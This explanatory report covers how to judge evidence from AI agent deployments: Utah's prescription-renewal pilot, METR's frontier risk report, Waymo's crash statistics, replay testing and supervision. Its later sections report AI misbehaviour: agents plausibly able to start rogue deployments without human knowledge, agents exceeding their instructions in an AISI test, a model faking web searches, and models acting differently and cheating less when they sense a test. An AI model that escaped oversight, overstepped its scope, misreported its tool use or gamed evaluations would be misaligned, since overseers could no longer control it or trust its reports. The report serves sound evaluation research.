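Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, criticised the pilot in a medical journal in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her concerns, including that nobody had planned to evaluate the pilot independently after launch or to publish the findings of Doctronic's own evaluation. She did not want the state to abandon the idea, and according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis", given the shortage of doctors in rural areas.

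On 20 April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, who chairs the board, described the state's message as "And no, you don't have a say in it." The members argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, and that without reassessment patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

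The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it was safe because a physician checked every renewal. The response also said that the state could change or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to review the data on agreement and escalations.

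The reply is a good argument against suspending phase one but a much weaker one for moving to phase two, when the physician's check would come too late to stop a bad prescription. The board gave the state access to medical expertise, but its role is only advisory, so it could not stop the trial or block the move to phase two. The five-member group overseeing the pilot had no doctors, according to ABC News.

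The state has since met some of these objections. It published the five-month data, set up a joint working group with the licensing board, and began an independent review. Its slides also list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The May memorandum acknowledged that nobody could yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, partly because patients choose whether to use the service.

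Fierce Healthcare reported seven months into the pilot that the pilot was still in phase one and the review was under way. Neither that report nor the state's slides name the reviewer or give any results. ABC News had reported in early July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's experiment also included pilots with three other companies.

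The review will be most useful if the state publishes it before phase two begins, and if the reviewer chooses which cases to read. If the reviewer only recalculates the 91% figure, the review will not test whether the company's physicians judged the cases correctly.

### Outside access to four AI companies

Few outsiders have had as much access to AI companies as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Although the report covered ordinary internal use rather than a deployment trial, the same questions arose about who could see the evidence and who could publish it.

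Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public details that METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

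METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

METR was unusually open about the limits of the arrangement:

- A company could withdraw at any point before it had approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part.
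- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR relies on good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

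The right to withdraw silently may be the most serious of these. A company that disliked its private report could have left, and the public would have seen a report on three companies with no sign of a fourth. The supplier with twenty pilots raises the same problem, except that here the evaluator agreed to it in advance. The right may still have been a sensible compromise, since some companies might have refused to take part without it.

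These limits all tend to make the report milder, so they cast more doubt on its reassuring conclusion, that rogue deployments could not be highly robust, than on its warning that small ones were plausible. METR stood by both and wrote that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about the redactions, but they have more reason to trust it because it described its own compromises.

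METR could judge the evidence and publish its conclusions without permission, which many outside reviewers cannot do. But it learned about the companies' monitoring largely from information they chose to share, and the arrangement gave it no power to stop anything. In the shop, the equivalent would be a reviewer who had tested the agent herself and could publish what she liked, but had to ask the manager how closely the supervisor was watching it.

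### What a trial can show without outside review

A trial that no outside party has reviewed can still provide good evidence of failures, because a company rarely has a reason to invent errors by its own product. Google funded the AMIE study, for example, but the team's report that a supervisor had to correct a mistake about a patient's surgery is still credible.

Readers can use the errors a shop admits to set a lower limit on its error rate. If the shop reports 5 wrong refusals in 1,000 independent requests, readers can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 0.2%, assuming all five were errors. To set an upper limit, they would also need to know how many other errors the shop missed or left out.

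Doctronic had little to lose, though, by admitting that its AI was often too cautious. Its admission that a physician questioned 9% of recommended renewals is more convincing, because it weakens the case for removing the physician.

A company can also release its logs so others can recompute the results and disagree with its judgements. For the shop, a useful release would include every request, the agent's actions and replies, the relevant order and policy, the agent's version, and the monitor's score, with customers' personal details removed. Outsiders could then count the errors under a stricter definition and find problems that the shop did not think to look for.

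Numbering every request in order when it arrives makes omissions easier to spot. Suppose the released log contains only 960 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Even if an outsider finds no errors in those 960, the agent's error rate in the trial could be anywhere from 0% to 4%, depending on the missing 40. The shop can also publish a cryptographic hash of each day's log that evening. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code, so if the shop later edits a conversation, the released log will almost certainly not match the published hash.

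None of this proves that the log was accurate when the shop made it. If the software recorded a refund that never reached the customer, the log will still match its hash. To catch the error, an outsider would need another source, such as the payment company's records or a few customers' bank statements.

Medical conversations are harder to release because patients may be identifiable even without their names. But Doctronic or the state could let others check the main results by publishing only a table of counts, showing how many requests the AI recommended or escalated, what the first and second physicians decided, and how the company rated each disagreement. Doctronic's proposal already promises to log every decision point and make the logs available for review. With those counts, anyone could have worked out what the 91% and 97% meant, and how uncertain they were, without piecing the answer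 together from news reports.

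## Comparing the agent with what it would replace

To decide whether to keep its agent, the kitchenware shop needs to compare the agent's error rate with its staff's. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of valid refund requests and the staff 8%, going back to the staff would mean more valid requests are refused. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the US highway safety association similarly complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes many deaths.

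Organisations also tend to count human errors less thoroughly than an agent's. Suppose an auditor reads all of the agent's chats and finds every wrong refusal, but the shop learns of its staff's wrong refusals only when the affected customers complain, and only one in five does. The staff's 8% rate of wrong refusals is then recorded as 1.6%, and the agent's rate looks three times as high as theirs when it is actually lower.

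### Ways to make the comparison

| Design | What the shop does | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | Reports the agent's error rate alone | Nobody knows how the staff would have done on the same requests |
| Before and after | Compares the staff's November with the agent's December | Requests and policies change, and if the shop brought in the agent after an unusually bad month, errors would probably have fallen anyway |
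| Matched historical rates | Compares the agent with old staff records for similar requests | The shop can match only on what the records contain, and staff may have logged few of their own errors |
| Random assignment | Lets software send each request to the agent or the staff by chance | The agent may pass its hard cases to the staff, who may also work more carefully during a trial |
| Same cases | Has the agent and the staff each decide every request separately | Only one decision takes effect, so nobody sees where the other would have led |

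Random assignment is usually the best choice, because chance tends to balance the groups even on things nobody recorded. But the shop has to count each request under whoever received it first. Suppose the agent receives 500 requests, gets 9 wrong and passes 50 hard ones to the staff, who get 10 of those wrong. The staff also get 25 of their own 500 wrong. Counting by who finished the request gives error rates of 2.0% for the agent and 6.4% for the staff. Counting by who received it first gives 3.8% and 5.0%. This second comparison is fairer because the shop would have to deal with those 50 hard requests either way.

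When the agent and the staff decide the same cases, neither gets harder ones, but someone still has to judge who was right. If the shop treats the staff's decisions as correct, a perfect agent will be marked wrong whenever the staff make a mistake. One side may also rely on information the other gathered. In the AMIE study, for example, clinicians could read AMIE's interview.

### What "no significant difference" can hide

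Suppose the shop randomly assigns 100 valid requests to the staff and 100 to the agent. The staff wrongly refuse 5 and the agent wrongly refuses 8. The difference is not statistically significant, but that does not justify the supplier in announcing that the agent performs as well as the staff. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the agent being about 4 percentage points better to about 10 points worse. Over 50,000 valid requests a year, 10 points would mean 5,000 extra wrong refusals.

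If the true error rates were 5% for the staff and 10% for the agent, a trial of this size would show a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

A non-inferiority trial requires evidence that the agent is not much worse than the staff. Before the trial starts, the shop sets a margin, the largest increase in errors it would accept. The agent passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. With a margin of 2 points, the agent in the example fails, because the interval includes an increase of 10 points. The trial was too small to show whether the agent is worse than the staff. Even if each group had made exactly 5 errors, the interval would have reached 6 or 7 points.

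If both true rates are 5%, the shop needs about 1,860 valid requests in each group for an 80% chance of passing. That would take about 15 weeks at 250 a week across both groups.

The margin is a judgement about acceptable harm. A margin of two points would allow 1,000 extra wrong refusals a year, and the shop should be able to justify that number. If it chose the margin after seeing the results, it could pick 11 points and let the agent pass, even though the error rate could then more than triple. The shop should also keep comparing new versions with the original staff rate. If it compares each version only with the one before, three successive versions that are each 2 points worse would raise the error rate from 5% to 11% without any of them failing.

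Poor monitoring makes it easier for the agent to pass the comparison. Suppose the agent errs in 10% of cases and the staff in 5%, but the monitor catches only 30% of errors in either group. The recorded error rates are 3.0% and 1.5%, a difference of 1.5 points when the actual difference is 5. The shop therefore needs to plant errors in both groups' work to learn how many its monitor misses.

### Waymo's driverless cars

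Waymo's driverless taxis probably provide the strongest evidence from any deployment so far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers, so the company compares its crashes with matched rates for human drivers.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Since drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. Waymo's published figures imply roughly these counts:

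| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals here are based on the Waymo counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

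Waymo also sorts crashes into 11 types. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The percentage reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, of which there were 88, compared with 169 expected.

Mismatched units can distort such comparisons. Police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles across the US in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If a company counts its own crashed cars and compares that rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3, its cars will look much worse than they are.

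### Mandatory reports and an outside count

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars, so outsiders don't have to rely on the crashes a company chooses to mention. But companies don't have to report their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' driverless cars crash.

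The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, used the reports to check Waymo's record. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Driverless Waymos were in 372 of these crashes, and the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of them.

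This step determines whether Waymo's crash rate is above or below the human rate of 4.06 per million miles. Counting all 372 crashes in about 50 million miles would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 64 gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The judgement is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were only "maybe" reportable, and the researchers counted them anyway. Waymo would reach the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308.

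The check also relied partly on Waymo. The company supplied the mileage, though it would have to be overstated threefold to erase the difference. Companies also write the crash accounts, and their wording can influence readers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify such accounts. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way.

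Jang's study compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it can cover every company that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes' share of all crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. These figures can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do.

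### Disputes over the benchmark

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, prefers to compare driverless cars with a careful driver rather than the average one, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, opened an investigation. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that, by Koopman's standard, the important question is whether the car should already have been going more slowly among double-parked cars and visible children, however fast it braked.

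Another possible benchmark is drivers of newer cars, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so the age of human-driven cars seems to explain little of the difference.

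However, robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* rates New York's for-hire vehicles as 14 times safer than the city's average driver. According to Gothamist, the same report puts Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times the for-hire fleet's.

The choice of benchmark is reasonable, but the 1.5 is weak evidence. It comes from comparing Waymo's crashes in other cities with for-hire crashes in New York, and serious crash rates vary greatly between cities. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. The report's researchers also acknowledge discrepancies in the city's data. Waymo says no public data would allow a proper comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

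### Location, road type and empty cars

Even within one region, the benchmark depends on the area it covers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers' is 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, while IIHS used a much larger urban area that includes Oakland.

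Teoh and colleagues still found that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, although this was based on only five Waymo crashes. For all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was 35% lower there, 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, which are too few to conclude much from.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the engineering professor Henry Liu, who considers the comparison unfair because Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both analyses exclude human freeway driving, which answers part of this objection but means that neither supports a claim about freeways. Even so, 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without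 mileage by speed limit, nobody can say how much this difference affects the result.

Koopman also points out that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without a passenger, so there is often nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injury. Waymo has a good reply. Airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

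Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff in unusual situations. The results therefore apply to the cars and those staff together, just as the AMIE results apply to an agent with a physician watching.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. In that study, human drivers had about one vehicle in a fatal crash every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

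Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, though Zipper notes that they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that this was worse than the American average of one death every 80 million miles or so. But at the human rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would be expected to have 2.8 fatal crashes over that distance, so two looks slightly better than average. Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is better or worse than the human one, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

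Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports another death in August 2026, when a different vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo has driven about a seventh of that, which is also slightly less than the 275 million miles in the RAND study, a figure that assumes no deaths.

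### What other agents lack

Crashes are relatively easy to count because they leave damage and someone outside the company usually knows about them. But crash counts miss some dangerous behaviour. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district listed 19 occasions when a Waymo illegally passed a school bus. None of these would appear in a crash rate unless the car hit something.

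Many errors by office agents are similarly hard to see, since a customer may never learn that a refusal was wrong. Medical harm may appear only months later, and hospitals' own systems miss about half of it. Some damage by software agents, such as a deleted database, is as obvious as a crash, but a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Nothing like NHTSA's reporting rule requires a refund agent's owner to report each error, either. Doctronic's monthly reports to Utah come closer, but they depend on a single agreement with that state. Driverless cars show that reports of failures are not enough without a measure of use, such as mileage. For agents, the equivalent measure would be the number of tasks of each kind, including the ones that went well.

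Most office and medical trials are also far too small to match Waymo's evidence. Coding agents are used on a very large scale, and Anthropic alone searched about 481 million transcripts for serious incidents. But a search for serious incidents does not measure the error rate in ordinary work, and there is no equivalent of police records for human programmers' mistakes.

The shop could build its own small human benchmark by having an auditor read a random mix of staff and agent replies, with the names removed, and apply the same definition of a wrong refusal to both.

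## Applying the result to other users, tasks, versions and conditions

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent made fewer errors than the staff during the trial. The shop now plans to run the agent for a year, through the January returns, on the supplier's next model, for a new range of gas cookers, and with nobody watching the chats. It can use the trial's error rate to predict how the agent will perform only if these changes make no difference, or if it can work out how much difference they make.

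### Listing the differences

Engineers who assess driverless cars define the conditions behind a result narrowly. Salako and Muhammad assign each result to an "operational slice". One of their examples is urban driving on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on version 5.2 of the software. If the same car drives slightly faster than that, its results count towards a different slice.

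By that standard, next year's refunds will always differ from the trial's in some way. The shop can work out which differences matter in three steps:

1. List every difference between the trial and the intended use, including the agent's version, tasks, authority, users and supervision.
2. For each difference, ask how it could change the error rate. If nobody can think of a plausible way, write down why and move on.
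3. For the remaining differences, look for evidence, such as trial results for the same kind of case, a calculation or some new cases. If there is none, the safety claim does not cover that use.

| In the trial | Next year | How it could change the error rate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few late returns | Many in January | Late returns are harder to judge | Trial results for late returns, reweighted |
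| No gas cookers | Some | The agent may not know the safety rules | New cases |
| The supplier's current model | Its next model | It may misread a policy that the old one read correctly | Old requests replayed through the new model |
| A supervisor | Nobody | Errors she would have corrected reach customers | Her log of corrections |
| A blue website | A green one | No plausible way | None needed |

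The second step works best if somebody tries to prove the claim wrong. In assurance templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as ten wrong refusals in the first week of January. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, as when the shop discovers that its trial included no late returns. They also suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim.

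The same steps apply to bad results. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI correctly responded that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. To show that the result doesn't apply to ordinary use, a developer would need to run the agents with the filters on and the prompts corrected.

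### A different mix of cases

Suppose the agent errs on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of unusual ones, such as late returns. If 10% of requests are unusual, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If 40% of requests are unusual in January, it becomes

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

The overall rate has more than tripled although the agent is no worse at either kind of request.

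This reweighting is justified if the error rate for each kind of request stays the same in the new setting. That is plausible if January's late returns resemble those in the trial, but less plausible if they come from new customers who write in another language. The shop also has to know the new mix of requests, perhaps from last January's records, and to define "unusual" without looking at which requests went wrong. If it puts a request in the unusual group because the agent failed on it, the 5% means very little.

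Reweighting also increases the effect of uncertainty about the rarer cases on the overall rate. If the 5% error rate comes from 5 errors in 100 unusual requests, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With 40% unusual requests, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.6%, even if the shop knew the routine rate exactly.

A trial without errors can be reweighted too. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 clean requests were unusual. The 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is 0.30%, but the agent may err only on unusual requests, and 100 clean cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 2.95% on those. If unusual requests grow to 40% of the total, the overall bound rises to 0.4 × 2.95%, or about 1.2%. This is four times the original bound because unusual requests have become four times as common. As a rule of thumb, a shop with a clean trial can multiply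 its bound by the largest factor by which any kind of case becomes more common.

Reweighting fails for a kind of case that never appeared in the trial, because that factor is infinite. The shop can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. If 2% of next year's requests concern gas cookers and the other 98% have an error rate of 0.59%, the overall rate will be between 0.58%, if the agent gets every cooker request right, and 2.58%, if it gets them all wrong. This range counts a mistake about a leaking cooker the same as one about a saucepan, so a rate that looks tolerable could still include dangerous mistakes.

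Task length also matters when applying a trial's results to other tasks. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks. It then recommended that evaluations reflect the mix and length of runs in real deployment.

### More cases and more copies

If an agent makes a certain error with probability 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the error won't appear in a trial of 1,000 cases. In a million cases, it should appear about 100 times. A supplier that sees 100 complaints after a clean trial therefore needn't conclude that anything has changed. The trial didn't rule this out, since its upper bound of 0.30% allows for up to 3,000 errors in a million cases.

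The figure of 100 is an average, and the errors may come all at once. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, and each shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day that the agent refuses every refund. If the failures are independent, about one shop is affected each day, and its staff can probably cope. If the failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty model update, all 1,000 shops are affected on the same day, about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case the supplier has to help every shop at once.

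Shared faults also make large trials less informative. If all 1,000 shops ran four-week trials at the same time, they would record about 28 bad days in total if the failures were independent. If the failures shared a cause, there would be a 97% chance of recording none. As with correlated actions within a session, the thousand trials would provide about as much evidence as one. The agents in Kim's experiment were similarly correlated, with fifteen of the sixteen choosing the same defective material.

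Agents can also cause problems together that none of them would cause alone. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that other safety-critical industries have long recognised hazards that arise from interactions between components when no component has failed. For example, the refund agent might promise a customer a replacement pan just as a sales agent sells the last one. The customer would then have neither a pan nor a refund, even though both agents followed their instructions.

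A trial with one agent can't test interactions between agents. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 among 10 agents to 499,500 among 1,000. Agents may also influence each other without running at the same time. In AISI's test, some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so later runs were not necessarily independent of earlier ones.

### A new model, prompt, tool or permission

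Suppliers often change an agent several times a year, and each change weakens some of the old evidence:

| Change | What could go wrong | Old results that probably still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model makes errors that the old one never made | Few about the agent, but the record of what customers ask for |
| Prompt | A new warning about overpayments leads to more wrong refusals | Those for tasks that the new wording is unlikely to affect |
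| Tool | The agent misreads a new stock system | Those for requests that do not involve stock |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from £100 to £500, so mistakes cost more | Those for refunds under £100 |

A new model is usually the biggest change. AISI's test covered seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the intended scope. According to Scientific American, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The absence of such actions in one of the other five models would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5. For the same reason, it matters that the AMIE study pooled results from two models.

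Evidence from before a small change can still be useful, though. Salako and Muhammad summarise conservative Bayesian work on this problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extended the method to use a driverless car's safe operation before a software change as evidence that it is safe afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. A related paper combines the earlier record with the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults, and shows that earlier operation can strengthen a claim when there is little data from after the change.

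Both results depend on what the assessor can justify believing about the change or the software. A simple calculation with the conservative formula for driverless cars shows how quickly doubts about a change use up old evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the old refund agent met its design target of 1 error in 10,000 requests. The new version can miss the target only if the old one did or if the change made the agent worse. The assessor can therefore add the two doubts together to get a cautious starting point. The shop wants 95% confidence that the new version errs at most once in 1,000 requests:

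| Chance that the change made the agent worse | Confidence that the new version meets the target | Clean cases needed with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | at least 90% | 830 |
| 2% | at least 88% | 1,058 |
| 20% | at least 70% | 2,329 |
| 40% | at least 50% | 3,270 |

The classical method, which uses no earlier evidence, needs 2,995 clean cases. The old record therefore saves no testing if the assessor sees more than about a 34% chance that the change did harm. An assessor might be able to justify using the 2% row after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, but it is hard to see how they could justify it for a new model.

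### Replaying old requests

The shop can reduce its doubts about a new version by trying it on old requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of users' conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader examined real conversations with the new model so the researchers could check their forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

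The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they usually got the direction of the change right. In the categories where a comparison was possible, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The largest errors arose mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked mattered less than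 one might expect, at least between these releases.

Surprisingly, for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall as the replay. The replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Since nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, this is a good reason to run it.

The shop could replay 1,000 logged requests through the new version at little cost, provided the replay uses a dummy payment tool. Suppose the new version reaches the same decision as the old one in 940 cases. An auditor can then read the other 60 and judge whether the new version is better or worse. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make. It also tests only the next reply in each chat, because the customer's later messages were responses to the old agent.

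A replay can't show much about new capabilities either. If the new agent can arrange a courier and the old one couldn't, the old chats contain no examples of it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about any step change in what a model can do. A replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including one.

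A model's error rate can change even while its version number stays the same. In the OpenAI data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases. Updates to OpenAI's instructions to the model and other adjustments after release probably caused some of this variation. The shop should therefore ask its supplier to report such changes as well as new models.

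### Removing the supervisor

Carlucci and colleagues analyse coding agents at an AI company as part of a system that includes the people who instruct and oversee them, the monitoring software and the company's policies. The shop likewise tested an agent together with a supervisor, so removing her changes the system even if the agent's code stays the same.

Suppose the agent makes an error in 2% of cases and the supervisor corrects 70% of those errors before they affect the customer. Errors then affect customers in 0.6% of cases. If the shop removes the supervisor, that rate rises to 2%.

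A trial without harm can reveal surprisingly little about the agent if the supervisor was good. If the agent errs with probability *p* and she corrects a share *c* of errors in time, harm reaches customers with probability *p* × (1 − *c*). No harm in *n* cases therefore gives an upper bound on the agent's own error rate of

*p* ≤ 3/(*n* × (1 − *c*))

For 1,000 cases, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 1% if the supervisor corrects 70% of errors, 3% if she corrects 90%, and 30% if she corrects 99%. An excellent supervisor could therefore have kept customers safe even if the agent made errors often.

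The solution is to log every correction and count it as an agent error. The bound returns to 0.30% if the supervisor corrected nothing, no customer suffered harm, and the shop would have noticed any harm.

When the supervisor leaves, customers who learn that no human is watching may also try more tricks, and the staff may take longer to notice a new kind of problem. Oversight can also weaken while the supervisor is still there. Carlucci and colleagues describe how ordinary variation in daily work can gradually erode safeguards. For example, a supervisor who watched every chat in the trial may be watching one in five by the summer because the shop has given her other work.

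They also found that public documents on how AI companies govern their own use of agents describe who can expand a deployment but don't identify anyone with the authority to reduce it. Someone may have that authority without appearing in those documents. Before the supervisor leaves, the shop should decide who can bring her back and on what grounds.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently without a supervisor. A language model may respond to signs of a test even if nobody programmed it to. Physical devices rarely pose this problem. A brake pad wears the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests only because engineers had written software to detect the tests.

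Conventional tests contain plenty of such signs. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

That experiment shows what the model can do when asked. Test awareness was less common when the model wasn't asked, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning still included references to being evaluated in 26.8% of runs in one group of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

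Recognising a test matters for safety evidence only if it changes what the agent does. Several findings suggest that it sometimes does:

- *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. When researchers suppressed some internal features linked to a sense that a situation was fake, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more.
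- Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card hardly indicates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.
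- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a sentence to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, it barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, on one artificial task, and calls it very tentative.

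AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says the study also found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them.

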